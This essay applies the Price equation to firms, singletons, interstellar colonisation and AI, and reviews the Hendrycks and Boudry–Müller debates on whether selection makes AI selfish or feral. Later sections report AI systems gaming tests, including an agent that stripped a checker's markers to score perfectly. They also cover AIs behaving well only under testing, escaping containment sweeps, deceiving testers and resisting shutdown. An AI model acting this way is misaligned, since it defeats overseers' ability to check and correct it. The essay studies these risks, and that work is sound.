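In the Price equation, deliberate design goes into the transmission term. If an engineer builds a new machine from an old one and makes it faster, Δz is positive for that machine. The number of descendants hasn't changed, so this improvement adds nothing to the selection term.

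In the extreme case there is only one machine. In a 1998 exchange on the Extropians list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a participant contrasted humans, whom evolution improved from outside, with an AI that improves itself. A single machine that rewrites itself has one ancestor and one descendant at each step. It has nothing to outcompete, so the covariance is zero and all of the change is transmission. The same would be true of a singleton with no competing parts.

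Transmission can overpower selection in larger populations too. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each learner learned from five singers in the generation before, and the trait was how unpredictable a song was. Predictable songs are easier to remember and sing, so a fall in unpredictability looks like an improvement in design. Nettle produced that fall in three ways:

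| What happens in the simulation | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|
| Singers of simpler songs attract more learners, who copy them without bias | Negative | About zero |
| Learners choose singers at random but simplify what they hear | About zero | Negative |
| Singers of complex songs attract more learners, who forget the difficult parts | Positive | More strongly negative |

The three graphs of average unpredictability look almost identical, although in the last case selection was pushing towards more complex songs throughout. The singers are invented, so the simulation can't show how often each case occurs in real music. It does show that steady improvement is not by itself evidence of selection, even where there is competition. Nettle expects transmission to matter far more in culture than in genetics, because people change what they learn in consistent directions,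 often deliberately. It is therefore misleading to call everything except selection "stochastic", as *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* does when it applies the equation to online communities.

Metzger could have replied that designers also differ, and that those who design successful descendants will leave more of them. We can test this by letting z be the designer's policy instead of a feature of the product. Selection then favours policies that lead to more descendants, as long as the descendants keep the policy they came from. An engineer who always builds machines that share her own priorities passes the policy on well. If each generation reconsiders its priorities from scratch, selection has little effect.

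### Do companies evolve?

Economists have data on companies that can test part of this disagreement. An industry's productivity, the output it gets from its inputs, is an average over its producers, weighted by their market shares. It can rise because the better producers gain share or because individual producers improve. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the Price equation comes from the same algebra as several splits that social scientists use, including one that economists apply to wage gaps. The rule is

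Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb,

where x′ is the later value of x. For an industry, b is a producer's productivity and x is its market share. Adding up bΔx over all producers gives the effect of changing shares, which corresponds to selection. The sum of x′Δb gives the effect of changing productivity, which corresponds to transmission.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan made a slightly finer split for American manufacturing plants in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001). Productivity rose by about 10 per cent between 1977 and 1987.

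| Source of productivity growth | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Plants improved, at their original market shares | 48% |
| Plants that started out more productive gained market share | −8% |
| Plants that improved also gained market share | 34% |
| New plants replaced less productive ones that closed | 26% |

The negative figure means that plants that started out more productive lost a little market share on average. In Price's version, the 34 per cent counts as transmission because it involves plants that changed, although it also reflects customers moving to better producers. When the economists used average shares and average productivity over the decade, plants' own improvement contributed 65 per cent, shifts in market share between plants 10 per cent and turnover 25 per cent. Selection among existing plants was weak by either method, but the closure of unproductive plants mattered.

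In *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (2015), Giovanni Dosi and colleagues compared manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and found that learning within firms generally contributed more to productivity growth than selection between them. Productivity accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in firms' growth rates, and changes in a firm's productivity mattered more than its level. This trait does covary with growth, but less than we would expect if markets reliably rewarded efficiency.

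In retailing, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in a 2006 paper that nearly all of America's productivity growth during the 1990s came from new shops replacing much less productive ones. Much of this came from chains opening new branches. A chain that opens another branch to the same plan comes fairly close to copying itself, even though people drew up the plan, so this is better evidence for Metzger than anything in the manufacturing figures.

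The split doesn't show why producers improve. Managers may adopt better methods because they fear bankruptcy, in which case competition causes the improvement without any company replacing another. Selection may also occur inside a company, when managers close weak product lines and expand strong ones. Frank explains that the Price equation can be applied again within each group, so what looks like transmission at the level of companies can contain selection among their parts.

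These figures also don't measure inheritance, the subject of Yudkowsky's main objection. Chad Syverson's 2011 review of research on productivity reports that a producer keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its advantage over its rivals from one year to the next. At that rate, 0.6 to 11 per cent of the advantage would remain after ten years. These percentages describe how closely a company resembles its own past, and its offspring might resemble it even less.

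The economic historian Steven Klepper traced company spinoffs in the early American car industry. More successful car makers produced more spinoffs, and their spinoffs tended to outlast other new entrants. These companies therefore had some variation, inheritance and difference in reproduction, the three parts of Lewontin's summary, so Yudkowsky's title goes too far if "evolution" means only change by selection. But by the 1930s three companies made most American cars, and there had been time for only a few generations.

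## Could a single authority or lasting institution halt selection?

A government can change which companies thrive by changing taxes and laws. An authority over the whole world might do the same for entire ways of life. Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that if unguided competition would otherwise eliminate everything people value, only such an authority could prevent it.

### Outsourced minds and endless work

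Bostrom describes two futures in which competition produces ever more capable beings and still ends badly. The first involves uploads, which are working copies of human brains that run on computers. Engineers learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that hires an arithmetic module only when it does its accounts is more efficient than one that keeps its own, and soon uploads also hire modules to phrase their thoughts and make their decisions. Those that keep doing these things themselves gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and complicated society without any conscious beings.

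In the second future, workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. A taste for jokes, music and sport helped our ancestors, but the fittest worker of the future might spend all its time on drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Art and play might survive as hard-to-fake signals of fitness, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom points out that auditors who can inspect a mind directly might assess fitness more efficiently.

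Modern prosperity is weak evidence against these scenarios. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, but uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light couldn't keep up with that population growth. Between its tenth and twentieth years, its territory would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow 1,024-fold.

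Bostrom doesn't claim that either future is likely. Both assume a fitness landscape in which beings with consciousness or leisure multiply less than beings without it, and he says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve this. Minds of roughly human design might be the most efficient, for example if a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it.

### Why a local solution would fail

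Assuming the premise is true, Bostrom considers two ways to save "eudaemonic agents", his term for beings that keep their consciousness and hobbies. One is to stop other types from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but new types could also appear when uploads swap modules, learn or mature. The other type also already exists, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure.

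The other way is to change the incentives. An authority could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that do their own thinking, which would remove the covariance between outsourcing and reproduction in the Price equation. Bostrom doubts that a free market would do this, even if most people wanted eudaemonic agents to survive. Each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so everyone would leave it to others.

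A single country could introduce such a tax, but it would fall behind. Suppose outsourcers' wealth grows by 3 per cent a year everywhere, and one country takes 1 per cent of that wealth each year to spend on the arts. After 500 years, an outsourcer abroad would be about 150 times as rich as one at home who started with the same amount. Countries without the tax would come to dominate, so selection would now act on countries instead of individuals. A singleton would have no rivals, which is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. But it could also become a permanent global tyranny, so he treats whether to promote one now as a separate question.

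The conclusion that only a singleton would suffice also assumes that a power that falls behind can't protect itself. If it could, eudaemonic agents might live indefinitely on the resources they already own. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because faster competitors would take everything unclaimed and leave them with a shrinking share of the universe.

### Racing for the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled the race for unclaimed resources that worries Bostrom. He wanted to predict how interstellar colonists would behave without first guessing their motives. In his model, a colony grows in one star system and then launches "seeds", ships that found colonies elsewhere. If a colony launches N seeds and must launch A of them for one to survive the trip, the average number of successors per colony at the uncrowded front of the expansion is

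G = N/A.

Suppose G is 2. Some colonies could then launch a little sooner or aim a little farther, which would lower their G but still leave enough successors to carry on. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until G falls to 1, when any faster strategy dies out. At a stable front, a colony may launch a million seeds and still leave only one successor on average.

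Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilisations. They also have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the front. This is a more precise version of the argument about discount rates that Hanson used against Clemmensen in 1996.

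He states the assumptions behind these results and says they aren't the only reasonable ones.

| What the model assumes | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| Colonists' values vary, or can mutate | One founder sends out exact copies |
| Each colony acts on its own values | Every ship carries a lasting commitment to common laws |
| Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems | A treaty or a singleton allocates them in advance |
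| The expansion lasts long enough for selection to dominate | Settlers cross the reachable universe in a few long jumps |
| Technology has stopped improving | New inventions keep changing which strategy is fastest |

A singleton that controlled every launch could remove the top three assumptions at once. Hanson doesn't deny this, and wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He and Bostrom can therefore agree about what selection does to uncoordinated colonists, which leaves them to argue about whether anyone will gain control before the ships leave.

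The assumption about time is also open to dispute. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's many short hops with long-range settlement that takes only a few generations, where selection has fewer chances to change values.

### Three ways to keep a choice

One can ask what would have to be missing for evolution to decide the future. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, and the larger groups tended to win fights over territory. People had no way to organise a worldwide vote on whether to adopt farming.

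Assadi's flowchart asks three questions in order:

1. Will there be a world government?
2. If not, will there be strong coordination among many powers?
3. If there is neither, will defence have a strong advantage over attack?

Three noes lead to an evolutionary future. A yes makes it possible to avoid one, but doesn't guarantee it.

**World government.** The largest political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to modern superpowers, and if that trend continues, it ends in a single government. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Countries might gradually hand power to international institutions, but the present ones have little power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that is building a bomb, but can't use force to stop it.

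The other route is conquest, which might become possible if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. Assadi says the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. That probably overstates the effect, since the economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share at about 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870. Nuclear weapons also let much poorer countries deter richer ones.

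A world government would also have to last. If its chance of collapse were only 1 per cent a century, it would have an even chance of surviving about 6,900 years, a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by coordinating among themselves, without help from the state. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. On a much larger scale, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

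Rivals find it harder to avoid fighting through a deal when they can't trust one another's promises. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed land 60–40 instead of fighting. The stronger country now has even more power and can demand the rest. Assadi discusses several remedies, including money held as security and "treaty bots", robots that both sides build to enforce an agreement.

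A 2015 programming contest showed how a jointly built machine might go wrong. Contestants had to write an inspection program for nuclear disarmament that looked correct but could give false results, and the winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi is doubtful, because a large neural network may be no easier to read than a brain.

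Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. The expansion of the universe may eventually protect groups of galaxies in the same way by isolating them, though not for tens of billions of years.

Until then, people with unusual values might still keep up by competing as hard as everyone else and pursuing those values once they are safe. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that colonists who want to create happy lives can wait until the race is over. Their probes need only carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion, or a hundredth of a light year over 10 billion light years. Only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so this lag would not be decisive, as it eventually would be in an endless universe. Hanson accepted that the plan could work for colonists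 with enough foresight and self-control, and Shulman replied that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

The flowchart also gives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. In the formula below, W means world government, M means strong multilateral coordination and D means a strong defensive advantage:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no M | no W) × P(no D | no W and no M).

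Someone who puts each factor at 50 per cent gets a bound of 12.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent with three equal factors, they would have to be about 79 per cent sure of a yes at every stage. The conditions matter here, as they did for Silver and Carlsmith. If the distrust that prevents a world government also wrecks treaties, the middle factor might be 80 per cent, which raises the bound to 20 per cent.

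Assadi intends these figures for a world in which humanity survives and keeps control of its machines, so they should be lowered to account for the chance of extinction or an AI takeover. The bound also depends on an assumption that the flowchart omits, that competition always overrides people's choices once all three safeguards are missing. This assumption fails if selection is weak, as Yudkowsky thinks it is among companies, or if it favours what people would have chosen anyway.

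### Storing values and enforcing them

In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it possible to keep an institution's values fixed for millions of years. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions persist for a very long time. *What is lock-in* reports Riedel's definition, in which the values of an AGI singleton are locked in if they don't change over time.

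Human institutions lose their original purpose partly because their members die and their successors disagree with them. Written instructions also leave gaps that later readers fill in their own way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a technical solution to each problem.

Error correction solves the problem of storage. Suppose that each bit in a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any day, that the copies fail independently, and that a machine compares them daily and restores the majority version. With three copies, a terabyte of data would suffer about 24 uncorrected errors a day. With nine copies, the chance of even one such error in a billion years would be about 1 in 2,700.

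Interpreting a constitution is harder than preserving it, because even a perfectly preserved text may be vague. The institution could store AI systems that understand its founders' intentions, or emulations of the founders, and consult them about new cases. It could also compare working systems with the stored originals and reset any that have drifted.

AI systems could also enforce the rules, so the institution wouldn't depend on soldiers or officials who might change their minds. The three argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They mainly claim that this is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

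William MacAskill's "Persistent Path-Dependence" (2025) uses similar mechanisms to answer the view that the effects of almost everything we do, short of causing or preventing extinction, will fade over time. Path-dependence means that where a society ends up depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. Past regimes have fallen because rulers died, rivals grew stronger or new technology changed the balance of power. MacAskill argues that AI-run institutions, much longer lives and an eventual end to technological progress could remove many of these causes.

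He also suggests that star systems may be far easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles them could keep them indefinitely. If so, lasting influence wouldn't require a singleton. But the systems would first be settled in the kind of race Hanson modelled, so people who want to influence that race would need to agree on rules before it starts.

### Drift, decay and rivals

The calculation about nine copies assumes that they fail independently. A flaw in software that they all use, or an official with access to all of them, could change every copy at once. An institution must also learn in order to cope with anything new, and its aims may change as it learns, as Bostrom warned when he discussed uploads. Resetting it helps only if someone can tell that its aims have changed. The dispute about drift therefore depends on whether a system can reliably check the goals of another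 system that is at least as complicated as itself.

Hanson expects a different kind of decay. As Assadi notes, he has pointed out that legal systems, firms and software all seem to decay with age, and a world government would have no competitors to expose its decay or replace it. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the same lack of competitors could make a totalitarian world state unusually stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. They disagree about whether an institution needs competition to survive or only to stay efficient.

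A world government could still face rivals from other civilisations. Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem would return whenever civilisations from different planets met. In an October 2004 discussion of Bostrom's essay on the SL4 list, one member argued that two civilisations would hardly ever reach superintelligence at about the same time, so the older one's head start would matter far more than a little inefficiency. Michael Wilson replied that the real problem is competition within a single civilisation. The head-start argument is reassuring only if ours is the older civilisation.

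A singleton's colonies could also become rivals, since its orders would take years to reach even the nearest stars. Bostrom suggests giving every probe a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. Safety standards would improve with technology, so that the chance of defection approaches zero.

The chance that somebody defects also has to fall quickly. Suppose it is 1/2 in the first generation of colonies, 1/3 in the next, then 1/4 and so on. The chance that nobody has defected after 99 generations is then only 1 in 100, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the chances of defection are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that nobody ever defects is one half. Whether Bostrom's plan works therefore depends on how fast the safeguards improve compared with how often colonies reproduce.

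### Losing influence without a takeover

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI system rebels. Today's institutions serve human interests partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill these roles more cheaply, strikes and boycotts lose their power, and even voters may have less influence over a state that no longer relies on their work.

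Competition drives the process, as it does in Bostrom's scenarios. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies falls behind other countries. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. For example, companies that make money without human workers can spend it on lobbying for laws that suit them.

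A singleton would remove the competition between countries, but it might not solve this problem. A world government that runs entirely on AI would not need its citizens any more than a company that runs entirely on AI would, and it could keep its constitution unchanged while people lost any practical means of enforcing it. Supporters of lock-in can answer that the government's AI systems would be loyal to the constitution and would enforce it on people's behalf. The disagreement is about whether people can keep their influence over institutions that no longer need them.

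Many governments that live off oil instead of taxes pay little attention to their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found a large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it, although Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

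## Would selection make AI systems selfish?

The argument about gradual disempowerment works even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, expects competition to change the systems as well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
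2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because selfish agents will outcompete any altruistic ones that developers manage to build.

He supports the first premise with Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They will resemble earlier agents because developers customise existing systems, and even a system trained from scratch reuses old designs and data. Some designs will also spread further than others. He argues that web browsers already behave like this. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

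"Selfish" is a technical term here for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often to the disadvantage of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person unemployed often counts as selfish in this sense, so the conclusion that selection would make AI systems selfish can be true without being very alarming. Hendrycks's more alarming claim is that successful agents will deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

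He reaches this conclusion by comparing two rules. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has every option the first has and some others, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Software generations could take minutes, so the effects would build up quickly.

Whether the extra options are profitable depends on the penalties. If a crime earns $1 million and costs the company $30 million one time in twenty, the company loses an average of $500,000 per crime, and the law-abiding agent is fitter. Hendrycks mentions fines that are smaller than the profits, but he would need to show that such fines are typical.

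The first premise also needs more than Lewontin's conditions, because they can be met while selection has hardly any effect. Hendrycks writes that any resemblance between generations is enough for natural selection to apply, and that the Price equation formally justifies the conditions, but the equation holds however weak selection is. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) still says only that selection "may be" a dominant force, but concludes that future AI agents "will" have selfish tendencies.

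### How Darwinian is AI development?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that dog breeding meets them too. They argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in this very broad sense, but his claim about selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which the environment does the selecting rather than a person.

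To make the difference precise, they use the concept of a "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations. The space has several dimensions, each measuring how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of natural selection in one respect.

| Dimension | Clearest cases | Marginal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Copies so poor that no change lasts, or so exact that nothing changes |
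| Supply of variation | Mutation and sex keep producing new variants | Most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Similar designs do about equally well | One small change can ruin a good design |
| Reasons for success | The individual's own features | Luck or position, as when cells multiply in a growing body |
| Reproductive specialisation | Only some cells, such as eggs and sperm, found the next generation | Slime moulds, which have no clear division of this kind |
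| Line of inheritance | From parents to offspring | Companies that copy their rivals' products |
| Direction | Nobody plans the variants or chooses among them | Breeding and engineering |

Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the clearest cases of natural selection on several of these dimensions. Digital copying can be almost perfect, and Hendrycks doesn't say whether most changes will come from errors or from designers. Engineers also make big leaps and borrow from rival systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" when this happens.

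Borrowing from other lineages makes a family tree harder to draw, but it doesn't necessarily slow adaptation. Bacteria take genes from quite different lineages, which helps them become resistant to antibiotics sooner because they needn't wait for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might do something similar by working out what it needs to survive and finding code that provides it.

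Most of their case therefore depends on people directing the process. They can foresee some of the effects of a change, and they decide which systems to keep.

### Dogs and foxes

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when the two philosophers wrote. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; it didn't emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Breeders can also select for unselfishness, as they have with many dogs by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding.

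Belyaev's fox experiment, which Metzger apparently had in mind in 2004, is also a good test of this claim. It began in Siberia in 1959 with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm. The researchers scored each young fox on its reaction to a person but did not train them, so that any tameness would come from breeding. Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that foxes in the tamest class whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Their share of the pups kept rising after the tenth generation, reaching 35 per cent in the twentieth and between 70 and 80 per cent by the time she wrote.

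The team also bred a line for aggression towards people and got increasingly hostile foxes. Both lines met Lewontin's conditions, so nobody could have predicted from those conditions alone which kind of fox to expect. This strongly supports Boudry and Friederich's main point. It also supports their warning that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Another, less comforting lesson from the foxes is that selecting for one trait can change others. Trut reported that tame foxes more often had floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, although nobody had selected for these. Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in 2019 that fur farmers had bred the foxes' ancestors for decades and that some of these traits predated the experiment. But biologists have many other examples of such correlated traits.

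Unlike a fox, an AI system might also work out what the experimenter is scoring. A selfish system could then behave well during tests to survive them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so this behavior can't explain how selfishness evolved. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address the danger from a system that became selfish for some other reason, such as a flaw in its training. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave those scenarios aside.

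Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies would not necessarily weaken the breeders' control. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive industries. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list everything that could go wrong. Engineers also understand AI systems less well. But early plant breeders still chose which plants to grow, even though they knew nothing about genes and occasionally produced a poisonous potato.

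Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one kind of case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time, selection could make them dominant and hard to switch off. They therefore conclude that people must always control how AI systems reproduce.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In "Evolvable AI", published in PNAS in April 2026, biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels argue that this condition may soon fail. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argue that in an ecosystem, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

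Their evidence includes Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and released it into a block of computer memory. Random errors altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs to make room, usually the oldest. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts then became immune, and others took over the parasites' processing time to copy themselves.

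Nobody designed the parasites, and they had no intelligence. Tierra is therefore good evidence of what happens when programs copy themselves with errors and compete for space. It provides no evidence of how likely AI systems are to face those conditions, because Ray built them all into the simulation. His programs also never left the simulation, and Tierra's runs tend to produce little that is new after an early burst of novelty.

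Müller and colleagues also cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, beginning with one. In each round it picks agents from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, and each one rewrites its own code. The new versions then try to fix real software bugs, and those that still work join the archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from a test called SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, another set of coding problems, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model behind the agents stayed the same.

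In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people chose both tests, so they still determined which agents had offspring. He is right that this is breeding, but agents can meet the breeders' criterion without doing what the breeders want. When Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

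Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestication mainly because farmers select for traits like the taste of milk or the size of a corn cob, which don't affect how easily they can control a cow or a crop, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that programmers have been selecting chess computers for ability for decades, and the machines now beat every grandmaster without being any harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

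Chess programs are a weak test, because they do nothing except choose moves. The objection also doesn't require the AI to want power. A more capable system can find more ways to satisfy a badly chosen criterion, and its owners will have more trouble noticing them. Boudry's two possible sources of dominance also leave out correlated traits, which can change when people breed a population for something else. Nobody has shown that intelligence and dominance are correlated in this way, so Müller and colleagues have identified a risk of breeding for intelligence without showing how large it is.

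### A market for arithmetic

An experiment from October 2026 shows how correlated traits can keep a breeder from getting the intended result. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 AI agents. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

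One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another charged them one unit for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). A third, neutral condition had no money, and the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
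|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with terse prompts lasted longer. Language models do arithmetic more accurately when they write out their working, so the market selected for wrong answers even though it didn't reward or punish accuracy. The agents never learned the payment rule or whether their answers were right, so none of them was working out how to exploit the market.

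The neutral condition gives a rough estimate of the transmission term in the Price equation. Rewording the prompts seemed to raise accuracy even without selection, although with only ten runs this could be chance. If the effect is real, selection in the token market lowered accuracy by more than rewording raised it.

None of these agents became selfish in the sense that worries Hendrycks. The customers were also unrealistically passive, because real ones would stop paying for a service that was wrong nine times out of ten. But the experiment does show that selection under human rules can produce a trait that nobody wants. By his own definition, Boudry could call this domestication with a badly chosen criterion, but it matters more here whether someone notices the problem and changes the rule.

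Competition among language models doesn't always make them less cooperative either. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game where they could give to one another, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise the next. Cooperation rose among agents built on one company's model, fell among those built on another's, and showed no reliable trend among those built on a third's.

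### Who are the breeders?

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify the model. A company may select for docility, but later users may select for attention-grabbing posts or for getting past a filter. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and different aims tend to produce different breeds instead of one selfish type. If a criminal breeds an AI for fraud, the criminal's intentions explain the harm.

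Boudry's reply works for the criminal, who knows what trait he wants. It is less convincing for a platform that promotes whatever keeps people watching, because a trait can spread there without anyone wanting or even noticing it. Darwin called something similar "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Boudry and Friederich mention this category but mostly treat selection as either blind or directed.

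### Controls that breed resistance

Müller and colleagues expect that attempts to contain an evolving AI will select for AIs that escape containment, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one program in 10,000 is good at hiding, and each security sweep destroys 99 per cent of the ordinary programs but only half of the hidden ones. The ratio of hidden to ordinary programs then rises fiftyfold with each sweep, so hidden programs make up about 0.5 per cent of the survivors after one sweep, 20 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three.

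Boudry accepts this and expects that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but he disputes that it would be catastrophic. Some computer viruses already change their own code to avoid detection, and for decades virus writers and antivirus companies have adapted to each other without either side winning permanently. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks feral AI could win permanently only if it improved itself so fast that defenders had no time to respond.

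Computer viruses are a reasonable comparison for the difficulty of eradicating feral AI. They are a weaker guide to how much harm it could do, since a virus can't plan, persuade people or invent a new kind of attack. Parasites are a weaker comparison still, because they need their hosts alive, and it isn't clear that a feral AI would need people. Boudry mentions in a footnote that our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. He calls humans an exception because the animals were much less intelligent, and adds that a feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI systems as well as people. So his optimism depends on those systems being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and staying loyal.

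### The letters of July 2026

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticisms, titled "Domesticated, not feral", on 2 July 2026, along with an answer. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) quote his complaint that they "overstated" how close the danger is. Boudry continued the argument on his blog, and his *What Does AI Want?* responds to most of their points.

Müller and colleagues' most specific point is that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will miss the failure about 90 per cent of the time, but we should expect about ten catastrophes in a million uses. Boudry says that dog breeders judged their animals by behaviour for thousands of years. This rebuts the claim that such selection is blind, but it doesn't solve the problem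 of rare failures, which matter much more in a system that runs millions of times than in a single dog.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whatever its source, and that systems could use this leverage to gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry says that language models only appear to deceive, because a real deceiver has something at stake. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps spread its genes, but in Boudry's view a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. However, developers use test results to help decide which models to release and build on, so they can choose a model because it gave a false impression in a test. Boudry's better evidence is that AI companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving, which selects against deception, or at least against the kinds that testers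 can detect.

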